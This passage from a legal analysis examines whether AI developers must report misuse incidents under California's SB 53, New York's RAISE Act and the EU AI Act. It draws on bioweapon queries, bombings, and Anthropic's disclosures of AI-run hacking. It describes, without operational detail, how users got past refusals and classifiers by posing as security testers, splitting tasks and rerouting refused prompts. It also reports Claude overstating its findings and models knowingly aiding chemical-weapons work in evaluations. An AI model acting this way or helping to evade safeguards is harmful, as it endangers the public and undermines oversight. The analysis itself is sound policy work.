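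The neighbouring categories support this. For weight theft and loss of control, the legislature wrote "death or bodily injury", which one victim satisfies. It could have used the same phrase for weapons, but it used a term with a high threshold instead. It could also have required a report based on risk alone, as it did for a model that deceives its developer.

#### The case for the wide reading

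The wide reading starts from the words "harm resulting from". They read more naturally if the materialisation of the risk is the dangerous event, such as a gas attack made possible by a model, and the harm is whatever that event does to people. If the materialisation were itself the deaths of more than 50 people, the harm would have to be something further that follows from those deaths, which makes little sense. The text also attaches no number to "harm".

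People do sometimes speak of a risk as having partly materialised. If a town faces a risk of a flood that would destroy a thousand houses, and a flood destroys only ten, many people would agree that the risk had materialised, though not in full. Others would say that the town had a smaller flood and narrowly escaped the one it feared, so ordinary usage probably can't settle whether the risk materialised.

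SB 53's purpose supports the wide reading more strongly. The legislature found that prompt reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A report about 12 victims could warn them much sooner than one about 51 that a model was giving attackers usable help. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A supporter of the narrow reading can answer that even after a disaster with hundreds of victims, the authorities might not know that a model was involved unless its developer told them.

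The wide reading gets weaker support from the 24-hour duty to warn an authority of imminent danger, which applies only once there is a critical safety incident. On the narrow reading, a developer would not have to give this warning about a gas attacker until his weapon had already hurt more than 50 people or caused a billion dollars of damage, so the warning would come late. But the duty would still be useful for weight theft, loss of control and deception.

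#### How large the risk must have been

Under the wide reading, a company must still show that the risk was catastrophic. Suppose the man made enough gas to kill hundreds of people, but the station's ventilation cleared most of it. His attack threatened more than 50 people, so it clearly created a risk of the required size.

If he had made only enough to hurt about a dozen people, the attack could never have become a catastrophe. But the definition concerns the risk from the developer's deployment of the model, not from one customer's plan. A prosecutor could argue that a model that gave this help to one attacker would give it to others planning larger attacks, and that the station attack was the first sign of that risk coming true. This argument seems to go too far in most cases, because the definition also refers to mass casualties from a "single incident". A court that accepted it would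 probably apply it more readily to an attack that could itself have hurt more than 50 people.

#### What officials and commentators have written

The Assembly committee's analysis has passages that support each reading. In favour of the wide reading, it describes the aim of incident reporting as identifying and mitigating potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". It also gives an example of a critical incident that a developer would have to report to law enforcement, in which the developer detects that its model "helped develop a bioweapon", and the example does not mention any victims.

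Two passages in the analysis support the narrow reading. One describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The other lists a late change to the bill that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

None of this evidence is strong. The bioweapon example fits neither reading, because the definition begins with the word "harm" and the weapon has hurt nobody. The example may date from an earlier draft, since the analysis elsewhere paraphrases the definition of catastrophic risk with "rights in money or property", which was no longer in the bill. The remark about 50 deaths is imprecise because it leaves out serious injuries, and it describes the size of the risk, on which the two readings agree. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* identifies the late changes as the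 addition of "death or bodily injury" to weight theft and loss of control. Those changes did not affect the catastrophic-risk category, and an attack with 12 victims has actually resulted in harm. California courts may consult committee analyses when a statute's words are ambiguous, but an analysis with passages on both sides is unlikely to decide a case.

Commentators on the act have mostly discussed the definition in connection with whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI describes "catastrophic risk" as relatively broad in some respects but limited to harms above a high threshold. Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* calls the definition of a critical safety incident a high bar. Both descriptions fit the narrow reading well but do not rule out the wide one, which has the same threshold for the risk.

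Cal OES, which receives the reports, has not resolved the question either. As of August 2026, its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page had no guidance on the definitions. SB 53 expressly authorises Cal OES to make regulations about which federal reporting standards may stand in for the state's, but gives it no similar power to explain what a critical safety incident is. The Department of Technology's review of which models and developers the act covers does not have to include incidents.

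A court or the legislature is therefore more likely to provide an answer. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. That case might produce a ruling on the definition if it relies on SB 53. However, Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the act did not cover the break-in and that the act's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. The legislature may act sooner, since Newsom's recommendations of 18 November 2026 include broader incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

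The wording of SB 53 probably favours the narrow reading, because it defines the risk by the size of the disaster. The wide reading is still plausible, and the instruction to construe the act liberally gives a court a reason to choose it. A cautious company would report the station attack. It might hesitate, because it would have to explain on Cal OES's form why the event qualifies, and so write that a catastrophic risk had materialised, or at least might have. SB 53 lacks the EU Code's provision that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company could partly protect itself by writing that it was reporting because the definition was unclear.

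### New York's original definition

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 would have required a report of the station attack with much less argument. It used the term "safety incident", which covered two sorts of event. One was a known case of "critical harm", the act's name for a large disaster. The other was an event from a list of four, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the list:

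- a frontier model acts on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals or maliciously uses the model's weights, or the weights escape or become available by accident;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- there is "unauthorized use of a frontier model".

The last two items would have covered a great deal of misuse. If a user got past a model's refusals and obtained expert help with a nerve agent, the company's controls had arguably failed and the user had violated its terms. The test was whether the event gave real evidence that a disaster had become more likely, even if no one had been injured.

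This requirement would have excluded most trivial violations. A student who uses a chatbot to cheat in an exam may break the company's terms, but his cheating is not evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. But the act did not define "unauthorized use". It could mean any use that the company's policies forbid, or only use by someone without permission to access the model, such as a person with a stolen account. Under the second meaning, a paying customer who sought help with a weapon would have been an authorised user, and the company would have had to ask instead whether its controls had failed critically.

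Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, a higher threshold than California's, or at least $1 billion in damages. The law covered harm that a model caused through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was broader than California's in that it also covered harm from a model's conduct, without meaningful human intervention, that would amount to soliciting, aiding or abetting a wide range of crimes if a human did it. A prosecutor could have argued that a chatbot that coached a bomber was aiding his crime, and that nobody at the company intervened in its answers. The company would have replied that the bomber's own involvement counted as human intervention.

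The original act was also kinder to companies in one way. It had a rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", which in a case of misuse would be the user. Such harm did not count as the result of the developer's activities unless three conditions held:

1. the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
2. the user's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities;
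3. the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or better safety procedures.

A developer with good safeguards could have used the third condition to argue that a disaster caused by a determined attacker was not a critical harm. California's definition has no such condition and requires only a material contribution.

The table applies the two readings of California's definition, and New York's original definition, to the station attack and some variations. In every row, the model gave expert help that the attacker could not have found in public sources.

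| What happens | California, narrow reading | California, wide reading | New York, as signed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police seize the gas before the man releases it | No report | No report | Report likely |
| The gas seriously injures 12 people | No report | Report, if the risk was large enough | Report likely |
| The gas seriously injures 60 people | Report | Report | Report likely |
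| An ordinary bomb seriously injures 60 people | No report | No report | Arguable |

### Why New York adopted California's definition

The original definition never took effect. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, and Hochul proposed to bring it much closer to SB 53. She signed the original text on the understanding that lawmakers would make her changes in the new year. Her stated reason was that the country's leading technology states should have a common benchmark while the federal government had not set one. A single definition also meant that companies would not have to run two tests on every incident.

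Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the original bill in the Senate, introduced the replacement on 8 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the whole original article, including its definitions. It changes "safety incident" to "critical safety incident", with California's four categories, and "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk". It also contains the same ambiguous phrase about harm from the "materialization" of a risk. Once the amendment passed in March 2026, unauthorised use of a model no longer counted as an incident on its own, however much it revealed about the danger.

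The change also widened the duty to report in some ways. It lowered the casualty threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50 and removed the rule about intervening human actors. The duty now covers every frontier developer, whereas the original act applied only to those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. For misuse, these additions matter little, because few cases come near either threshold and the loss of the increased-risk test affects many more.

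The history could influence how a New York court reads the new definition, because lawmakers dropped an earlier one that covered dangerous events without victims. It would be hard to persuade a court that the new text still covers an attack that police prevented. The history is less helpful with the 12 victims in the station, because the harm has already happened and the dispute is only over how much harm the act requires.

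### Where New York still differs from California

The main remaining difference is how much a company must know before the time limit for reporting starts. In California the limit runs from "discovering" the incident. SB 53 does not define that word, so a company could argue that it has discovered an incident only once its investigation confirms one. New York's much shorter limit runs from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the consolidated text of the provision. The reasonable-belief standard was already in the act that Hochul signed in December, and it remained after the rewriting.

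A reasonable belief depends on the facts the company has, so the company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision. Suppose the gas in the station example harms people slowly. On the first day 12 people are in hospital, and doctors announce that another 70 inhaled enough to cause serious lung damage. The company finds the attacker's conversations in its logs the same afternoon. In New York it would probably have to report straight away, even on the narrow reading, because the facts support a reasonable belief that more than 50 people have suffered serious injuries. In California it might argue that it had not yet discovered an incident, because nobody had confirmed the number.

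New York's reasonable belief standard covers every element of the incident, including the number of victims, the model's contribution and whether its help was expert-level. The "reasonable likelihood" standard in the EU's Code of Practice applies only to the link between the model and the harm. But New York requires an incident that "has occurred", so a reasonable belief that a user will attack next week is not enough.

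Two smaller differences make the wide reading a little harder to defend in New York. The legislature copied many of California's findings, but it left out the words about malicious uses, hacking and biological attacks from the sentence on catastrophic risks. It also left out California's instruction to construe the act liberally. A company's lawyers could cite these omissions, but the omissions probably don't exclude misuse, since New York's list of dangerous conduct still includes helping someone make a weapon.

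New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor, such as the user in a misuse case, "may be responsible" for the harm. This provision is probably meant to let a company report an attack, or defend itself in a penalty case, without accepting blame. It does not state that blaming the user removes the duty to report, and such an exception would be strange because the weapons category assumes that a user is involved.

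New York can resolve the ambiguity more easily than California can, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. A rule could explain whether 12 victims are enough. If a rule also required reports of misuse that harmed nobody, companies would probably object that the office was restoring a test the legislature had repealed.

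Illinois joined the two states when SB 315 became law in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the Illinois framework as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it. The Illinois definition of an incident is therefore likely to be close to California's, but it could still differ. The RAISE Act as first signed covered the same subjects, yet its definition of an incident was far broader than California's. A company with users in Illinois should check a case of misuse against SB 315's own definition, even if SB 53 does not cover it.

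## A user seeks help with a weapon

The best-documented attempts to use a chatbot for biological work that could also contribute to a weapon appear in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. All five cases involved working scientists who got round the company's regional blocks to use its model, Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld their names and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

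A law might require a report at any of four stages. One of these five cases went through two of them, when the model refused and when it later gave some help and Anthropic banned the accounts. In the other two stages, police arrest a user who has obtained dangerous material, or the user attacks and people are hurt. None of the five cases is known to have reached either of those stages, so the user in them is hypothetical. New York's law does not apply until January 2027, but its definition leads to the same answers as California's.

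### The model refuses

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to work at a military research institute, studying changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and escape immune defences. Such gain-of-function research can help scientists design vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

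The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic investigated anyway and linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent prompts to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and the affected AI companies.

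Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 required Anthropic to tell those authorities anything. The blocked request caused none of the four harms in the EU definition, and California's weapons category also requires harm.

If an attack had followed and the competitor's model had helped with it, the competitor would have owed any report, because its model contributed to the harm. Anthropic would have had the clearest evidence of what the user wanted, but its model would have contributed nothing. The competitor might have seen only an isolated technical question and not connected it to an attack. The three laws' reporting duties are to public authorities, so they do not require one company to alert another.

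### The model gives partial help and the company bans the account

The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban. Claude then helped edit outputs from the chikungunya project, which led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Claude also wrote much of the code that routed biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce needless refusals. Anthropic says it is banning further accounts as it finds them.

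Editing is modest help, but even if Claude had given a complete procedure for making a weapon, no report would be due until the procedure led to harm.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July 2026. Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell any authorities, and The Decoder says the law did not require it to.

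That seems right under SB 53 and the AI Act, since the coverage does not mention anyone being hurt. That includes the most alarming user in Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, who received detailed instructions for making ricin, a deadly poison, and mentioned killing his parents. The 24-hour duty to warn of imminent danger would not have applied, because it requires a critical safety incident. People familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether users were planning real attacks or testing the chatbot. The definition that New York repealed would have made it much harder to leave such a case unreported.

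### Police arrest the user before he attacks

The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose another customer of the covert platform, unlike the scientists, wants to kill people. Claude refuses some of his requests and answers others, and Anthropic bans him. He uses what he has learned to obtain a dangerous biological agent, and police arrest him before he can release it.

He now has the intent and the material, but he has not hurt anyone, so none of the three laws requires a report. The Assembly committee's bioweapon example is unlikely to change that in California.

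Two real cases come close to this stage. In one, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician on suspicion of preparing an attack for the Islamic State. They alleged that he had tried to make ricin, and an investigator said that ChatGPT and Google's AI search had guided him, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. If the plot hurt nobody, none of the three laws would have required Google or OpenAI to report it, however useful the answers were.

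vb.kg's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary of a BBC story, describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who spent two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested the man and found bottles of unidentified substances in his home. They also learned that he had looked for information on poisons, including ricin, and had tried to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. His lawyer says he was writing nonsense and took no practical steps. None of the three laws required OpenAI to alert the FBI, and because police arrested him before any violence, there was no harm to report afterwards.

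An accident could still require a report at this stage. If the hypothetical user infected himself and died or needed hospital treatment, that would satisfy the harm part of the EU test, because Article 3(49) covers harm to "a person" and does not exclude the person responsible. Contamination that made a house uninhabitable might also be enough. In California, either event could count only on the wide reading of "materialization", and only if the agent could have caused a catastrophe.

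### The user attacks and people are hurt

The EU requires a report if the man releases the agent, one person dies or becomes seriously ill, and the model's help was a direct or indirect cause. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, its report might also have to cover the man's earlier blocked requests, as near misses connected to the attack.

California and New York also require a report only at this stage, and only if the model's help was expert-level, contributed materially to the harm and was not publicly available in a similar form. The amount of harm required depends on which reading of "materialization" is right.

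| Stage | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | No report | No report |
| The model gives partial help and the company bans the account | No report | No report |
| The user obtains material and police arrest him | No report, unless the material has already caused a listed harm | No report; arguable on the wide reading if the material has already caused harm |
| The user attacks and people are hurt | Report after one death or serious injury | Narrow reading: report above the threshold. Wide reading: report after any harm, if the risk was large enough |

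A biological attack may also be hard to recognise. Anthropic points out that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. The casualties from one release would probably count as a single incident even if people fell ill over several weeks. But a company is unlikely to discover an incident that health officials mistake for a natural epidemic, and its time limit for reporting does not start until it learns enough to suspect an attack.

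### How a company would establish "expert-level assistance"

Neither state defines "expert-level assistance". The phrase could describe the knowledge in the help or what the help enables the user to do. The first reading fits the text better, because "expert-level" describes the assistance, and the separate requirement of a material contribution covers its effect. Under that reading, instructions a teenager can follow, like the ChatGPT guides, could still be expert-level. A company might argue otherwise, but it can take an expert to turn a difficult procedure into simple steps, and beginners gain most from that kind of help.

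Anthropic's other cases show how a company might grade its model's help. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and that the models involved could not do expert-level biology. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. It supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans.

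That is much closer to an expert's work. But the application proposed to study how losing a gene weakens a virus, and the company would have to explain in a report how this helped someone make or release a weapon. It must therefore judge the purpose of the help as well as its quality, although Anthropic says it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields with both peaceful and harmful uses.

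The bird flu case also shows how safeguards can shift misuse to models that the state laws don't cover. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the riskiest work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which are weaker and have fewer safeguards. Anthropic has not published how many operations it took to train these two models. If it was fewer than 10^26 for each, neither California nor New York would require a report of any harm they contributed to.

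To judge the help a user received, a company needs the model's answers as well as the user's questions. In the Brazilian case, the farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI had given investigators only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. A company that has agreed not to retain a business customer's data may have neither, and the covert platform used a service with such an agreement to hide its content. In the orthopoxvirus case, more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days through a relay that looked like one account. In another case, a researcher told Claude to keep its descriptions of toxins vague in progress reports. Police might have to identify the weapon before the company could find the relevant conversation.

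The company is the first to decide all of this. If it concludes that the help was not expert-level, it files nothing, so Cal OES has no report to check against the conversation.

### How the public-information exclusion applies

To rely on the state laws' exclusion for public information, a company would need to find a published account and compare it closely with the chatbot's answer. If the account omitted a crucial step that the chatbot supplied, the two might not be "substantially similar", the phrase in California's text as AGORA reproduces it.

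The material edited in the chikungunya case apparently came from the scientists' own research, so there may have been no public version of it. The exclusion might then not apply, but the company could still argue that editing someone else's results is not expert-level assistance.

The exclusion is least useful when a model designs something new, because a new molecule would have no public source to compare it with. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher used Claude to redesign toxins by computer, and in another case, another researcher used it to build a system for optimising venom molecules. Both described largely therapeutic aims. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because the company built it to keep novices from information about known biological weapons. The classifier therefore mainly targets requests for which a company could most easily rely on the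 exclusion.

EU law has no exception for publicly available information and does not require the help to be expert-level. A provider could still argue that an attacker would have caused the same harm using facts from a library, but that argument would be harder to make if the attacker had relied on the chatbot throughout.

### What the evidence on uplift can show

Whether a model contributed materially to an attack depends partly on uplift, the extra ability that the model gives someone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public experiment on uplift to use hands-on laboratory work. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without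 human guidance on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

Only 4 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with language models being either a large help or a large hindrance. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

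Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimated that language models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

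The trial's comparison is close to the one in the state laws, because the control group could use public sources but not language models. The trial supports a company's argument that mid-2025 models seldom enabled a beginner to make a virus. But it measured averages, and a company deciding whether to report must consider one attacker. If his weapon worked, he belonged to the small minority who succeed, and his conversations are better evidence of whether the model made the difference. A record of the model correcting the mistake that had stopped him would matter much more than the trial's average result.

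The trial also did not test people with scientific training. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist quoted by Ynetnews, doubts that an amateur could make a viable virus, and compares the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. He and others think AI could be far more dangerous when used by people who already have technical skills. Anthropic's scientists and the Gujarat physician are closer to that group than to the trial's participants.

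Anthropic says its tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, well below the level at which a model could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has launched the most recent ones with stronger safeguards. By contrast, The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn.

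Tests can also show that a model will help with a weapon. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons while operating a computer. Nobody was hurt, so the results were not reportable incidents.

Such findings could still influence a later case. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a company that had published doubts about its model would find it hard to claim it could not have foreseen a biological attack. The findings would not establish what the model told a particular attacker or whether he used the advice.

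### Attacks with conventional explosives

Two attackers in 2025 reportedly consulted chatbots about explosives, a kind of weapon that the state laws do not list. On 1 January a US soldier shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Investigators found that he had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and evading the police, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. In May a man died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. Federal officials said that he had used an AI chat program, which they did not name, to research explosives.

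Both attacks predate the reporting duties. If they happened now, neither California nor New York would require a report under either reading, because the explosives were conventional and a person carried out each attack.

This gap also covers far more advanced weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts. If the group later killed 60 people with a conventional warhead, Claude's help might well have been expert-level and unavailable from public sources, but the state laws would probably still not require a report.

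Federal investigators posing as ordinary users persuaded four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help plan a power-grid attack and a bombing meant to kill many people, according to Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. Companies would not have to report this in the EU either, because it was a test and harmed nobody.

The EU definition does not depend on the type of weapon. Article 55 does not specify whether harm outside the EU counts, so it is simpler to suppose that the two attacks took place in European cities. The Palm Springs bombing would clearly meet the harm requirement. The bomber's own death, any serious injuries to others and the damage to the clinic could all count. The Las Vegas attack is less clear, because the bystanders' injuries were minor and the soldier shot himself. The clearest harm might be to the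 truck, which its owner could no longer use.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" allows a chatbot's advice to count as a cause even though a person built and set off the bomb. It is harder to decide whether the same harm, in its concrete form, would probably have happened without the advice. A trained soldier might have built some bomb anyway, but if ChatGPT's answers affected which materials he chose or how he used them, the explosion might have been different without them. For Palm Springs, the answer would depend on a conversation that the authorities have not published in full.

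Even if ChatGPT's answers clearly helped cause the damage in Las Vegas, the duty to report would depend on how "incident" is read. If ChatGPT gave only public information with warnings, as OpenAI said, it may have worked as OpenAI intended, in which case OpenAI would have nothing to report on the narrow reading. On the broader and likelier reading, a signatory to the Code would probably have to report the attack once it suspected with reasonable likelihood that the answers had contributed to the damage.

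In the Palm Springs bombing, a company would first have to discover that its own chatbot was involved. Signatories agree to follow police and media reports, so news that a bomber had used an unnamed chat program should prompt each of them to search for his account.

The word "indirectly" is hardest to apply in cases like the May 2025 school attack in Finland, an EU member state. According to ASIS, the 16-year-old attacker had spent months refining a manifesto with a chatbot. Help with the manifesto's wording might have made no difference to anyone's injuries, but advice on how to carry out the attack could have. A company would therefore have to separate the two kinds of help in its logs before deciding whether to report.

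## Two cyber campaigns: one mostly stopped, one that reached its victims

A company that finds a bomber's questions in its logs has to work out how much the answers helped him. The AI's contribution was easier to judge in the two hacking campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, because its coding tool, Claude Code, did much of the hacking itself. Claude Code is an agent, a model that can run programs and act on other computers as well as answer questions.

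Other parts of the legal tests are harder to apply to hacking. California and New York count a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervised the model and one incident could cause very large losses. The EU requires a kind of harm that hackers may not cause if they only copy data. Both campaigns predate SB 53, so applying it to them is hypothetical.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

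In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it believes, with high confidence, was working for the Chinese state. It labelled the group GTG-1002 (for "generative threat group"). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into only a few. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the group got into up to four, and that the US government was not one of them.

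Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity was so persistent. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities it did not name.

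In the full report, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. A person gave Claude a target, and Claude examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. People then decided whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

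These figures come from Anthropic's analysis, and outsiders have had little to check them against. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders look for the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists this as the main omission. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, made the same criticism and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered that the company had shared the indicators privately.

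Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but noted that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene. The outcome under the state laws would depend on that much more than on who the attackers were. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the US of using the issue to smear China. But SB 53 would not exempt a foreign state's operation, because its exemption covers only lawful activity of the US federal government.

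### Whether anyone meaningfully supervised the model

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as AGORA reproduces it, covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

#### The case that people supervised Claude

The word "no" applies to all three nouns, so an attack falls outside the definition if any one of them is present. GTG-1002's operators arguably supplied all three. They chose the targets and made the most damaging decisions themselves. Klein told CyberScoop that after Claude listed a target's systems, it waited for a human to review the list before testing them. He told The Wall Street Journal that the operators' typical replies included "Don't continue" as well as "Yes, continue".

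The operators also had a practical reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. Anthropic headed this part of its report "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision", and "supervision" is also a word the law uses.

#### The case that the supervision was not meaningful

A prosecutor would reply that "meaningful" must exclude some human involvement, and that a quick approval after hours of independent work is an obvious candidate. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing its findings and approving what to take. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, so nobody could have followed the attack as it happened. Between approvals it worked out which stolen passwords opened which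 systems and which data had intelligence value. A prosecutor would also quote Anthropic's description of the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

SB 53's purpose also helps the prosecutor. The legislature named AI-enabled hacking among its concerns about malicious uses and malfunctions, and malicious use always involves a person who wants the attack. If choosing a target and approving a few steps counted as supervision, the provision would cover little except models that attack on their own.

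A company could answer that the legislature meant that. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises the provision as covering attacks and serious crimes "caused by an AI system without meaningful human oversight", and the advocacy group ARI summarises it as "autonomous criminal activity". Both summaries fit a model that acts largely alone better than one whose operators approve each escalation.

SB 53 refers to human supervision without specifying whose, so an attacker's supervision could count even though it directs the harm instead of restraining it. If it did not count, even an attack in which a hacker dictated every command could be "unsupervised," and the supervision wording would exclude almost no misuse.

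The company has the better argument on these facts. GTG-1002's operators controlled the decisions that turned reconnaissance into a crime, and they provided some supervision, though it was minimal. The result might change if they had approved every request without reading it, or had told Claude at the outset not to ask for approval.

#### Attacks with fewer approvals

Some attackers have already removed most of the human approvals. The security firm Sysdig has described an extortion attack, named JadePuffer, in which a language model did nearly everything after the initial preparation. According to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, a person set up the infrastructure, found the first passwords and chose the victim. The model then explored the network, took over a production database, encrypted data and wrote the ransom note. When one login failed, the model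 diagnosed and fixed the fault in 31 seconds.

All of the person's known work came before the attack. "Oversight" and "supervision" ordinarily mean watching something while it happens, so this preparation probably would not count as either, and JadePuffer would meet this part of the state test if the model were a frontier model. However, Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* reports that the model set up a way to contact its handlers every 30 minutes. A company would need to know whether the handlers used it to send instructions.

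Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a similar case, in which a Russian-speaking criminal ran one set of agents that looked for and exploited weaknesses in live web applications "without human supervision". The criminal directed another set more closely, so a company might have to judge different parts of one person's activity separately. In most of the operations in the report, people still set the targets and reviewed what the model took. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes these people as overseers rather than hands-on operators, and an attack with a human overseer falls outside the state definition.

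#### What a company can know about the operators

A company sees only its own model's part of an attack. Anthropic inferred the role of GTG-1002's operators from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. If an operator read Claude's reports carefully and discussed them with colleagues before approving the next step, Anthropic's logs would show only a pause and a short reply. An operator who approved everything while doing something else could leave the same logs.

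New York's standard of reasonable belief makes this uncertainty more awkward for a company, because the duty to report can apply even if the company is not sure that nobody supervised the model. A company that emphasised an attack's autonomy in a blog post would also find it harder to tell a regulator that humans had been firmly in charge.

Newsom's September 2026 order might not help with this problem. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked officials how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which does not obviously cover an attack that a customer directs.

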